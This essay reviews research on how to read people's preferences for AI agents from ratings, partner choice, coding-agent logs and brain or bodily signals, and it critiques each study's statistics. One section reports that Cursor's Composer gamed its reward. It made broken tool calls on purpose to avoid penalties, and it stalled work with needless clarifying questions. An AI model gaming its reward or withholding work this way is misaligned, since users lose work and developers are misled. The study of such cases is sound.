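In the two experiments with stated preferences, people liked an agent slightly less when they thought it more competent, the opposite of what McKee and colleagues had expected. The most likely explanation is that, in this game, a selfish agent that plays well takes more of your coins. Consistent with this, people preferred the erratic selfish agent to the steady one. They also rated the selfish agents as somewhat more competent than the prosocial ones, so they may have treated selfishness as a sign of skill. McKee and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have encouraged this by making the game look like a contest.

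A partner's skill should be more welcome when both players want the same thing. Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues found in *Social perception in Human-AI teams* that warmth and competence both predicted how receptive people were to AI teammates. The Coins result is therefore a poor reason to build a less capable assistant.

The partner-choice experiment doesn't show whether the small negative effect of competence was real. If its estimate for competence was about as precise as its estimate for warmth, the 95% interval ran from roughly 0.8 to 1.25. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and its lower end is close to the 0.78 and 0.81 found earlier.

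### Whether the stated preferences matched the choices

McKee and colleagues report "a close correspondence between stated and revealed preferences" and conclude that what people say about agents at least partly reflects what they choose. The overall patterns do match, since people favoured the prosocial agents on both measures and perceived warmth was the best predictor of both.

But nobody in these experiments both compared two agents and made a partner choice, so the data cannot show whether a person's answer predicts their choice. Group totals can match even when many people choose differently from what they said. Suppose 60 of 100 people say they prefer Blue, and 60 of the same 100 later choose Blue. These could be the same 60 people, or only 20 people could have both said and chosen Blue, while the other 80 did the opposite of what they said.

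Another difference is that the stated preferences compared two agents, while partner choice compared one agent with playing alone. The similar odds ratios are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the two measures agree. The ratios of 2.23 and 2.63 describe how far a mark on a scale moved with the difference in warmth between two agents, and 2.10 describes how the chance of staying with an agent rose with that agent's warmth.

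The payoffs also make the choice harder to interpret. If the solo game had coins in both colours, a person playing alone earned three points for each one. With a perfectly cooperative partner, they earned three points for half the coins and two for the other half. Anyone fast enough to collect every coin would therefore have earned more alone, and might have left an agent they liked. Others may have stayed with a kind agent in order to exploit it. In the experiment with 101 people, one participant admitted stealing coins from an erratic agent "because it was easy", though they felt bad about it.

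The ratings also came just before the choice, which may have tightened the link between warmth and staying.

The Coins experiments therefore support using inexpensive preference questions to find out which kinds of agent people like on average. To learn whether stated preferences predict choices, a researcher would have the same people compare Red with Blue in a questionnaire and pick one of them for a paid game, with half the participants picking first.

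### Choices based on mistaken beliefs

People can choose badly because they misjudge their options. For about 200 of Ellis and Huang's participants, one agent was better than the other. Of these people, 56% picked the better agent, which was not significantly more than chance. With a sample this size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 49% to 63%.

Ellis and Huang can explain these poor picks because they also paid participants 25 cents for correctly guessing how many decisions each agent would get right. Most participants (82%) had picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so most were trying to get the better agent. Participants had to pick before either agent had made a decision for them, so they had little evidence of which was better. Without these guesses, a researcher might have concluded that the people who picked the agent with written instructions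 liked to feel in control.

In the same experiment, an agent that knew nothing about a person predicted 65% of that person's choices, compared with 71% for the agent with written instructions and 74% for the one with all 13 past choices. Two past choices were enough to match the agent with written instructions, if they came from the more difficult problems. Written instructions could have worked about as well as past choices, because instructions that an AI wrote from a person's 13 choices led to 73% correct predictions.

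Participants in the experiment did not fill in a questionnaire about an agent they had just used. Doing so is easier than describing one's attitude to risky lotteries, so the three-point gap between past choices and written instructions does not measure how much a developer would gain by replacing ratings with choices.

Beliefs also influenced people's choices in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Those who preferred to talk to an AI expected a human stranger to be far more judgemental. But people who then talked to a human for five minutes rated their listener as much less judgemental than they had expected. Some of those who avoided the human were probably avoiding criticism they would not have received.

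### Getting the partner one asked for

In these two experiments, 944 people asked for an AI or a human partner and then shared an emotional experience with a randomly assigned partner. Among the people who talked to the AI, those who had asked for it found it more empathic, and the conversation more enjoyable and satisfying, than those who had asked for a human. When a language model scored the AI's messages for empathy, the scores did not differ between the two groups, so the AI had apparently treated them alike.

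The study does not establish that getting one's choice makes a conversation better, because the researchers randomised only the partner. Among people who talked to the AI, those who wanted an AI and those who wanted a human may already have differed in how much they enjoy talking to machines. If people generally enjoyed getting their way, those who asked for a human and got one should also have given higher ratings, but their ratings did not differ significantly.

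The random assignment is more useful for checking whether people chose well. Those who had asked for an AI were 1.22 points more satisfied if they got one than if they got a human, so their choice was a good guide to what they would enjoy. Those who had asked for a human were also more satisfied with the AI, by 0.52 points, although their ratings of empathy and enjoyment did not differ reliably between partners. They may have misjudged what they would like. They may also have wanted another person to listen to them, which a satisfaction rating might not capture. The participants in Wenger and colleagues' studies, who chose human empathy but rated the AI's higher, may have wanted this too.

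If the researchers had always granted people's requests, only people who wanted the AI would have rated it, and it would have looked better than it is for the average person. Ignoring the requests avoided this but meant they had no consequences, so by the definition used here they were stated preferences. The researchers acknowledge that some participants, when asked again after the conversation, may have named one partner in the hope of getting the other. A compromise would be to tell people that they will get their choice four times out of five. The choice would then have consequences, and researchers could use the remaining fifth to see how each agent fares with people who didn't ask for it.

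### Habit and foresight

Even a short experience can change the next choice. After a five-minute conversation, 70% of the people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI the next time they had something emotional to share, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. The study assigned people to an AI or a human at random, so the difference came from the conversation itself.

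This complicates partner choice, because people have always just met the agent and may have had much less experience of the alternative. In Coins, they had played alone only in a short tutorial. The comparison would be fairer if people also played a full game alone, with the order balanced across participants. People who choose agents in daily use have much longer to form habits.

People also have to choose before they know all the consequences. The 500 people who compared three AI systems had only three exchanges with each. In another experiment from the same research, 1,364 people were split into groups that talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI over three weeks, or used no AI for the study. At the end, the sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with its real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). The sycophantic group did not spend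 less time with other people, and it consistently found its AI conversations more helpful.

The difference is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. They also assigned people to the systems, so the result can't show that people who choose a sycophantic AI come to regret it. But nobody could weigh a downside after three exchanges if it builds up over weeks and in a different part of life. A researcher can test for poor foresight by offering the choice again after a month, once people have spent equal time with the agent they picked and another one.

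## Reading preference from everyday use

Offering people the same choice again after a month is slow and expensive. People who use agents at work make similar choices every day, and the software records many of them. But while the researcher chooses the alternative in a laboratory test of partner choice, someone at work may keep using an agent because their employer pays for no other.

Coding agents leave the richest records. A programmer types a request, called a prompt. The agent responds by reading files, editing them and running commands, and the programmer replies with another prompt. A prompt and its response make up a turn, and a session is a series of turns. When the work is ready, the programmer or the agent can commit it, which saves the changes in the project's history, and push it, which uploads them to a shared copy.

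### What a programmer's actions can mean

| Action | As a sign of preference | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the agent's work | The programmer likes it | They did not check it |
| Editing or undoing it | They dislike it | It was a useful first draft, or the plan changed |
| Interrupting the agent | It was going wrong | They remembered something they had left out |
| Correcting it | It misunderstood them | Their request was vague |
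| Complaining | They are unhappy with the agent | They are unhappy with the deadline |
| Committing the code | They are satisfied with it | They commit everything as a backup |
| Returning the next day | They prefer this agent | The work is unfinished, or they wrongly believe the agent saves them time |

GitHub originally built Copilot, its assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, to get as many suggestions accepted as possible. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025), the company then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and then keep.

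Speed can affect acceptance too, just as faster loading might draw people to Blue. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which delays affected whether programmers accepted a suggestion.

### Ratings and actions in OpenHands

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, recorded the ratings and actions of people using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 people and tested models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Whenever the agent finished a piece of work and stopped, the chat window prompted the user to rate the agent's performance from one to five stars.

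Nearly 1,000 people rated 1,747 sessions, only about 5% of the total, and gave an average of 4.07 stars. Users sent more messages in rated sessions than in unrated ones, but the sessions differed little on the other 14 features that the researchers compared. Chen and colleagues infer that people who gave no rating probably ran into similar problems. That is plausible, but people with similar problems might still give different ratings.

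Satisfaction ratings were slightly higher in sessions where the agent pushed code (a correlation of 0.117) or committed it (0.101). Both correlations are statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but each action accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ratings. A developer therefore could not tell from a push whether a particular person was satisfied.

The correlations may be so small partly because the measures are weak. Most ratings were high, which leaves little variation to explain. The records also cover only the agent's own actions, so a programmer who liked the code and pushed it by hand would count as not having pushed. So would someone who only wanted an explanation of existing code and had nothing to push.

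Random error alone is unlikely to be obscuring a strong relation, though. If ratings and pushes each had a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation would be only 0.23. For the true correlation to be 0.6, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.2.

The other possibility is that ratings and pushes measure different things. A push shows that the code was good enough to share, while a rating also reflects what working with the agent was like. A programmer may push a working patch after an infuriating hour and give the agent two stars. A researcher can test this by improving the measures, for example by including pushes made by hand and leaving out sessions in which nobody wanted new code. If the correlation then rises sharply, poor measurement was much of the reason it was small, but if it stays small, ratings and pushes probably do measure different things.

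Even the meaning of a message count depends on the session. Chen and colleagues read 20 sessions with low ratings and found increasingly frustrated people sending repeated messages about failed tests and missing software, so many messages were a sign of trouble there. When people sent 32% fewer messages to an agent running on GPT-5 than to one running on Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers suggested that people had given up on GPT-5 earlier. When people sent more messages to an agent that showed them its plan, the researchers took the increase as a sign of engagement. Each interpretation is reasonable, but a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the ratings can make the count fit any result.

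### Predicting the missing ratings

Chen and colleagues also tried to use the unrated sessions. They described each session by 15 features, such as the person's tone, the kind of task, the agent's mistakes and whether it pushed code. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the rating from these features. Its predictions correlated at 0.29 with people's actual ratings. Language models that read the whole session did worse, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.23.

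The researchers combined real and predicted ratings with a method called prediction-powered inference:

adjusted average = average real rating + *λ* × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

The weight *λ* is larger when the predictions are more accurate. Suppose the real ratings average 4.1 stars, and the forest predicts an average of 4.0 for the rated sessions and 3.8 for the unrated ones. With a *λ* of 0.5, the adjusted average is 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 4.0) = 4.0. If the forest's predictions are generally too high or too low, the error cancels in the subtraction, as long as rated and unrated sessions are alike. The method can't correct for a difference that the features don't capture. For example, someone who gives up after three messages may leave nearly the same record as someone who got what they wanted after three.

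Chen and colleagues report that the method made confidence intervals about 40% narrower on average. This is hard to reconcile with the forest's accuracy. With a correlation of 0.29, even an unlimited number of unrated sessions should narrow an interval by only about 4%, because they would multiply its width by √(1 − 0.29²). A 40% reduction would require a correlation of about 0.8. The forest may have fitted the sessions in these comparisons much better than new ones, perhaps because some of those sessions were in its training data. If so, the reported intervals are too narrow.

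One of the study's main results is that people rated the agent higher when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4 than when it ran on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With real ratings alone, the 95% interval for the difference was about −4% to 12%, which includes zero. Adding the predicted ratings narrowed it to 2% to 8%.

People also rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 8% higher than GPT-5, although GPT-5 did better on six of seven coding benchmarks. When the researchers split the ratings into seven kinds of task to match the benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4 was rated higher in four. Some groups had as few as 35 ratings, so the overall difference is more reliable than the pattern across tasks.

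### Pushback and surviving code

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to code after an agent writes it. Its data came from almost 18,000 sessions by programmers who had installed a tool that publishes their conversations with coding agents and links each conversation to the code they commit. By September 2026, the collection contained more than 229,000 prompts.

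59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Programmers removed most of the rest, and the agents rewrote some of it. The researchers examined 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them, the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form.

A larger share of code survived in sessions where the agent wrote practically all of it (65.0%) than in sessions where the programmer also wrote some (55.9%). Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's work may have been better in those sessions, or programmers may have checked it less. The second explanation is more worrying because, in a separate security check, code from the sessions written almost entirely by the agent introduced about three times as many potential vulnerabilities per line as code from the shared sessions. Programmers may have kept some of that code because they hadn't noticed its flaws.

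The researchers also measured pushback, which includes correcting the agent, rejecting its work and reporting that something is broken. About 46% of prompts to the agent Claude Code were pushback. Programmers also interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns.

Baumann and colleagues compared the language model's labels for the prompts with those of two human annotators. Working separately, the humans agreed on whether a prompt was pushback 94% of the time. The model matched the labels they settled on for 79 of 100 prompts. The overall figure of 46% would be about right if the model's mistakes were evenly balanced, but the true figure could be about 21 percentage points higher or lower if they all went in one direction.

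This test measures how well the model reads prompts, not whether the programmers were dissatisfied, since nobody asked them. The model's instructions also define a change of plan as pushback, so "on second thought, skip the tests" counts even if the agent did exactly what the programmer first requested.

Frequent pushback did not usually mean that a session failed. Another language model scored 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success. The most common type of user kept the same goal and asked for precise adjustments. Users often interrupted when the agent had just finished a plan and was about to carry it out. A programmer who steps in at that point may simply be reviewing the plan.

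### Satisfaction in the wording of prompts

Programmers often reveal what they think of an answer in their next prompt. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested whether a language model could detect this in about 36,000 turns by 372 programmers at Google. The model labelled the tone of each prompt, from extremely negative to extremely positive. The researchers left out the first prompt of each conversation, because the programmer had no answer to react to. They also had to separate people's own words from pasted error messages, which the model tended to mistake for anger.

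Programmers' wording showed a negative reaction in about 7% of turns and a positive one in 1%. They pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in only 0.6%, so their wording provided more than 13 times as many reactions to study.

Nam and colleagues checked the model's labels against their own judgement and against programmers' thumbs ratings. Two of them labelled a sample of 50 turns from each category, and the model matched their final judgement 75% of the time (85% on negative turns and 69% on positive ones). On the 32 turns that had both a thumbs rating and a prompt the model had labelled positive or negative, the ratings and labels were clearly related, and the reported test result implies a correlation of about 0.5. The ratings are a more direct check of satisfaction than the human labels because they came from the programmers themselves, but the sample is small and excludes prompts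 the model labelled neutral.

The tone of people's prompts only weakly predicts whether they will stop using the tool. A programmer's average tone over four weeks had a correlation of only 0.15 with whether they used the assistant at all in the following four. People may keep using a tool they complain about because they have no alternative, or leave without ever complaining. Nam and colleagues therefore recommend using tone mainly to find conversations worth reading, which seems right because the signal is absent from more than nine in ten turns.

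### Separate signals in Agent Arena

Agent Arena is a public ranking of AI models that Arena, a company that evaluates AI through public use, launched in June 2026. Users give an agent real work, such as writing code or researching a topic, without being told which model controls it. Arena has since revised its signals, and Arena's guide from November 2026 lists four:

| Signal | What it measures |
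|---|---|
| Task completion (formerly confirmed success) | Whether the user's last click on the approve or disapprove button for a task was an approval |
| Praise or complaint | Whether the user wrote more explicit praise than complaint during the task |
| Steerability | How well the agent responds when the user corrects it |
| Bash reliability | How rarely the agent's commands to the computer fail through its own mistakes |

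Keeping the signals separate shows differences that a single rating would hide. Suppose a programmer corrects an agent four times before getting a working page and clicking approve. The task counts as completed, but the repeated corrections lower the steerability score. If the programmer never wrote any praise or complaint, there is nothing to count for the second signal. A developer can then see that people got what they wanted, but only after correcting the agent repeatedly.

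Arena originally measured steering effort as the share of corrections that led to a successful fix. If Red needed ten corrections and handled nine well, it scored 90%. If Blue needed only one and handled it badly, it scored zero, even though its user had far less steering to do. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* acknowledges that this gave models that made more mistakes more chances to pass. Since 30 September 2026, the score has included every response that Arena can judge, so getting something right the first time also counts.

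The overall score weights the four signals equally, so a quarter of it comes from failed commands, which a user may never notice. The overall ranking is useful for choosing a capable agent, but the first three signals more closely reflect what people prefer.

### Who rates, who stays and what they hand over

The people and sessions missing from everyday records can differ from those included. Busy programmers may rate an agent only when it delights or infuriates them. People who dislike an agent stop using it, so the average rating can rise without anyone changing their mind. SWE-chat omits sessions in which the programmer threw all the work away, because there was no commit to link them to. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if such sessions made up another 20% of the total and each scored zero for success, the average score would fall from 73 to 59.

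A change in who uses an agent can also look like a change in the agent. Between April and September 2026, the share of agent-written code that survived in SWE-chat rose from 44% to 59%. The agents may have improved, but the number of projects had also more than tripled, and a smaller share of sessions came from Claude Code. *GAUGE* (2026) found that simulated anxious and sceptical customers were equally successful with the agents they used, but their satisfaction scores differed by 1.2 points out of 7.

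The choice of tasks can even reverse a comparison. Suppose programmers trust Blue more and give it most of their hard problems:

| | Complaints on easy tasks | Complaints on hard tasks | Complaints overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (80 easy tasks, 20 hard) | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Blue (20 easy tasks, 80 hard) | 5% | 40% | 33% |

Blue draws fewer complaints on both kinds of task but almost twice as many overall.

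Random assignment solves this problem. If a computer picks the agent at the start of each session, Red and Blue get similar mixtures of people and tasks. With half easy tasks and half hard ones, users would complain about Red on 30% of tasks and about Blue on 22.5%. Agent Arena assigns models to sessions this way, and Chen and colleagues did the same with conversations in OpenHands. Arena then compares each model's results with those of the average model. Hiding the model's name also prevents its reputation from affecting people's reactions.

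Randomisation makes the sessions alike at the start, but what happens later can still distort the comparison, especially if one agent's unhappy users are less likely to respond. Suppose Red and Blue each get 1,000 sessions, and 600 people are satisfied with Red but only 500 with Blue. One person in ten clicks an approval or disapproval button, except among Blue's dissatisfied users, where only 4% click because they tend to give up early. Red gets 60 approvals and 40 disapprovals, an approval rate of 60%. Blue gets 50 approvals and 20 disapprovals, a rate of 71%, so it appears to be the better agent.

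Researchers can check for this problem by reporting how many people rated each agent. They can also pay the users in a small random sample of sessions to give a rating, so that nearly all of them do.

In Arena, the system may switch to a different model if a model's response is likely to fail and break the session. This helps the user, but it can make an unreliable model look better if Arena credits that model with the replacement's results.

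Assigning agents by session also makes it hard to tell which agent people return for. Someone who used Red in the morning and Blue in the afternoon may come back the next day because of either. To measure this, a researcher would have to give each person the same agent for several weeks.

### When the signals become rewards

Developers can also use these signals to train an agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company behind the code editor Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. The company releases a version of the model, records how users respond, turns their responses into rewards and adjusts the model accordingly. It can release a new version every five hours. The advantage over training with simulated users is that the reactions are real.

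In a test against an earlier version, the new version of the agent made edits that were 2.3% more likely to stay in the code, and its users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages. It also responded about 10% faster, which may explain part of the improvement.

The training also led to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and the company originally discarded examples in which it called one incorrectly. The model therefore received no penalty for broken calls and began to make them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Missing data of this kind would have made a comparison of agents less accurate, but in training it gave the model a way to avoid penalties.

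The other case was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Each question could look reasonable by itself, because questions are helpful when a request is ambiguous. But the company's own monitoring showed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and the company changed the reward.

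Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they are trying to get something done. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward by definition means a better model. The argument depends on that condition, which both cases show can easily fail. Users also react only to problems they notice. They will complain about a page that doesn't load, but code with a hidden security flaw may count as a success.

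A developer who trains an agent on complaints and on whether users keep its code therefore needs some evidence that isn't used in the reward. For example, the developer could give programmers the old and new versions for a week each, with the version names hidden and half the programmers starting on the old one, and then let them choose which one to keep.

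## Physiological signals

Usage records miss reactions that people never act on. A programmer who dislikes an agent's edit may accept it without comment, and the record will look the same as if they had liked it. Their body may still react, with slightly sweatier skin or a change in the brain's electrical activity, and sensors can detect this without interrupting the work. But sensors measure only physical quantities, such as voltage, so the researcher has to infer what the person was feeling, and from that what they prefer.

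### What the sensors record

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the small voltages that large groups of brain cells produce. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead and measures how much returns. The amount depends on how much oxygen the blood carries in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Active regions receive more oxygen-rich blood. The other common sensors measure the skin, heart and eyes.

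| Signal | Speed | What researchers take it to show | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Up to 1,000 readings a second; responds within a fraction of a second | Noticing an error; surprise | Blinks; muscle movement |
| fNIRS | About 5 readings a second; lags by 5 to 7 seconds | Mental effort; judging how well something is going | Movement; inattention |
| Skin conductance | Responds within a few seconds | Arousal, pleasant or unpleasant | Heat; movement |
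| Heart rate | About one beat a second; shifts over many seconds | Stress; effort | Caffeine; exercise; breathing |
| Pupil size | Often 100 or more readings a second; responds within about a second | Mental effort; arousal | Brightness of the screen |
| Gaze | As for pupil size | Attention | Layout; length and difficulty of a text |

A sensor can take readings much faster than the body responds. For example, it can measure skin conductance 1,000 times a second, but a person takes much longer than a millisecond to start sweating. This delay is a problem when an agent acts quickly, because the researcher may link a reaction to the wrong action. If a robot makes one move a second, it will have made at least five more by the time an fNIRS signal reflects the first. EEG is fast enough to avoid this problem if the researcher knows exactly when the person saw each move.

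### From a signal to a preference

Each signal in the table can accompany more than one mental state. If the woman's skin conductance jumps when Blue plays a risky card, she may be alarmed or thrilled. Psychologists use the term "reverse inference" for inferring a mental state from a signal. The inference is weaker the more often the signal appears without that state. Suppose her skin conductance jumps after 60% of the moves she dislikes and 40% of the others. A jump then multiplies the odds that she disliked the move by only 1.5.

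Even a correct inference about a player's mental state doesn't establish which agent she prefers. She may enjoy a partner that makes her heart race or makes her think hard. Low effort doesn't establish a preference either, because it may mean that she has given up on working with her partner, as some players did with Other-Play.

### Turning an error signal into a reward

An error-related potential is an EEG pattern that appears when a person makes a mistake or sees someone else make one. Several research groups have used it to train agents because it is closer to a judgement of an agent's behaviour than a raised heart rate is, and because people produce it without trying.

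Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, applied the method to a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles. The method starts with a person who wears an EEG cap and watches a robot. A computer filters the recording and cuts it into short segments, each timed to the moment the person sees the result of an action. A decoder, which is a program trained on segments already labelled as "error" or "no error", then estimates the probability *p* that the person saw an error. The arm's reward for each move combines this probability with the ordinary reward for the task:

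*r*(total) = *r*(task) + *α*(0.5 − *p*)

The task reward covers only successes and collisions, so without the brain signal the arm would learn nothing on most moves. The decoder estimates the probability *p* that a move was an error, and the weight *α* sets how much this signal counts. With a weight of 0.3, a move that is 80% likely to be an error lowers the arm's reward by 0.09 points, and a move that is 10% likely to be one raises it by 0.12. If an error is as likely as not, *p* is 0.5 and the signal adds nothing.

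| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate | Standard deviation | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 1.86 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that a moderate weight speeds up learning, while too much weight amplifies the noise in the signal and makes the arm overcautious. The average results fit this pattern, but their spreads are nearly as large as they can be for a rate between 0 and 1, so the success rate was usually close to either 0 or 1. If the standard deviations describe differences between training runs, the gain of 0.15 at a weight of 0.3 would have a margin of error of at least ±0.5 with five runs per weight, and about ±0.15 even with 60. Picking the best of five weights after seeing the results also inflates the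 apparent gain. Kim and colleagues write that small and moderate weights (0.1 to 0.3) reduced collisions, but the average was lower than without the signal only at 0.3, and it was higher at 0.1 and 0.2.

A more basic problem is that nobody watched the simulated arm. Kim and colleagues took EEG recordings of 12 people watching a real robot from a public dataset and played them back while the simulated arm was learning. They describe feeding in the segments one after another but do not explain how they matched a segment to a move. Without matching, the signal would contain no information about the moves, but matching would have required something other than a human observer to decide which moves counted as errors.

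The participants never stated a preference between robot arms, and nobody rated the trained ones. A related thesis, Kim (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes the goal as matching people's unspoken wish for a robot to keep its distance from obstacles. The thesis measured this as closeness to a path fixed in advance. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with the brain signal, 0% without it, and 54% with a detailed hand-designed reward. The highest of the three signal weights tested, 0.7, worked best, whereas in the other study a weight of 0.5 already made the arm perform worse than it did without the signal. The thesis used a slightly different formula, 1 − *p*, so the weights are not exactly comparable, but a developer could not take the right weight from either study.

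### Decoding agent performance from blood oxygen

The fNIRS studies did record people as they watched the agents in question. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 people for three tasks: moving a cube with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft in Lunar Lander, and flying a bird between pipes in Flappy Bird. Participants either watched an agent or controlled it themselves, for two to five minutes at a time. The agents they watched played well at first and sometimes switched to playing badly. The researchers then trained decoders to tell good play from bad, or to distinguish good, mediocre and very bad play.

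The results depended heavily on whose data the decoder was trained on. The table gives F1 scores, which fall with false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect score is 1. Except in the first and last rows, each score is an average over the six combinations of task and role.

| Data used to train the decoder | Two levels of play | Three levels of play |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's | 0.79 | 0.75 |
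| A group's, including that person's | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Other people's only | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Other people's, plus a fifth of that person's | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| None (guessing) | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The decoders did no better than guessing for a new person. Santaniello and colleagues report that calibrating them with some of that person's data improved the two-level scores by nearly 17%. This is a relative increase, and the calibrated decoders were still only slightly better than chance.

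The high within-person scores may also be inflated. Each example was a five-to-seven-second window, and a new one started every second or two, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If the researchers split the windows at random, nearly the same stretch of signal could have appeared in both training and testing. Scores also depend on how the signal is analysed. In an earlier report, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) raised one decoder's F1 score from 0.72 to 0.86 by using three summary statistics of the signal instead of six.

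The decoders were trained to predict the agent's performance rather than the participants' approval. A computer labelled the play, partly by comparing each action with what ten near-optimal programs would have done. Participants answered questions about their workload and things like sleep and caffeine, but the labels did not depend on whether they liked what they saw. Performance is a poor substitute for approval, as the weak link between scores and teamwork ratings in Hanabi showed. The decoders may not even have detected a judgement of performance. The worst robot arms moved abruptly and dropped or threw the cube, so the signal could partly reflect the sight of jerky motion.

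Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot arm. Adding the decoded signal to the reward, as in the EEG pipeline, made little or no difference. The arm learned faster when the researchers used the signal to adjust its estimates of how much reward each action would eventually bring. This advantage shrank when they added random errors to the decoder's output, so the arm benefited from accurate decoding.

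But the decoder had to reproduce performance labels that a computer had already calculated. The experiment therefore shows that information about performance helps a robot learn, but not that the participants' brains added anything the software lacked. Developers could have supplied the same information without a brain scanner. The researchers acknowledge that the labels may not reflect what participants thought, and suggest that future work capture preferences more directly.

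### Surprise and trust

Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, compared brain signals with people's ratings of trust. They recorded EEG from 24 employees of a US national laboratory who watched what they believed was a machine-learning program identifying letters. In each trial, an S or an H appeared, followed by the program's answer. The program was right 90% of the time in some blocks of trials and 60% in others. After each block, participants rated how much they trusted the program.

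Two brain responses were larger after the program's errors than after its correct answers. The earlier one came about a fifth of a second after the answer and was about the same size for both levels of reliability, which suggests it reflects noticing an error. The later one came half a second or more after the answer and was larger for errors by the more reliable program. Stites and colleagues connect this later response to surprise, since errors by that program were rarer. They note that no EEG response is specific to trust.

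Surprise is related to trust, because people are surprised by a mistake only if they expected something better. But every surprising answer in this experiment was wrong. An unexpectedly brilliant move might produce a similar response, so training an agent to avoid that response could make it predictable instead of good.

The brain responses were only weakly linked to what people said. Trust ratings were clearly higher for the more reliable program, but only one of 12 correlations between brain responses and ratings was statistically significant. In that case, people with smaller late responses reported more trust (a correlation of −0.49). The published *p*-value is 0.032, but correcting for all 12 tests would raise it to about 0.19. In a similar 2018 experiment, which Stites and colleagues set out to extend, people who trusted the system more had a larger response to its errors, but in the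 earlier brain response rather than the late one. The other 11 correlations do not rule out a relation, because a study of 24 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.55 or more.

### Gaze, heart and skin beside ratings

Eye and skin sensors are easier to use than an EEG cap. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared readings from several of these sensors with trust ratings. Forty people each read 12 answers to health questions, some written by human professionals and some by a language model. The researchers labelled half the answers as human and half as AI, regardless of who had written them. Readers trusted the AI's answers more than the professionals' (3.85 against 3.62 out of 5), but they trusted answers labelled as AI less than those labelled as human (3.67 against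 3.80).

The time between heartbeats varied more when people read answers labelled as AI (*p* = 0.025, not corrected for the number of bodily signals tested). Higher variability usually goes with lower arousal, so people were, if anything, calmer when reading these answers, even though they trusted them less.

Gaze can be just as ambiguous. Readers' eyes rested slightly longer at each point on the AI's answers, which they trusted more, and Sun and colleagues interpret this as careful reading. In a study of automated parking that Stites and colleagues describe, people spent more time watching the system they trusted less. Longer looking could plausibly reflect either careful reading or distrust, so a developer who knew only that people had looked at Red for longer than Blue could not tell which agent they trusted more.

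Sun and colleagues also trained a program to predict from gaze and bodily signals whether a reader's trust was high or low. It was right 73% of the time for people whose data it had not seen, compared with about 50% for guessing. It transferred to new people better than the fNIRS decoders did. However, all participants read answers from the same collection, so the program may partly have learned how people's eyes move over the texts that most readers trust.

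*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) cites similar accuracies of 68% for detecting trust from heart activity and 69% from skin conductance. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that facial expressions predicted trust in AI better than skin conductance, though skin conductance added some information. It may therefore be worth trying an ordinary webcam before electrodes.

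### Decoding satisfaction

The study that comes closest to measuring preference is about images, not agents' actions. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) aimed to help people who cannot easily speak or type, but they tested ten healthy participants. Each participant read 130 prompts, saw an AI-generated image for each and pressed a button for "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". They then immediately judged the image again, and the researchers excluded images with inconsistent judgements. The best decoder identified the answer from the EEG about 81% of the time. It used only the signal up to 0.3 seconds before the button press, so it was probably not just detecting finger movement.

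Here the target was a stated preference, a considerable advance on decoding a robot's performance. Accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the study excluded inconsistent answers, which removed many close choices. Some prompts also tested plain correctness, such as whether an image contained the right number of objects, so the decoder may have detected mismatches between prompt and image more than taste.

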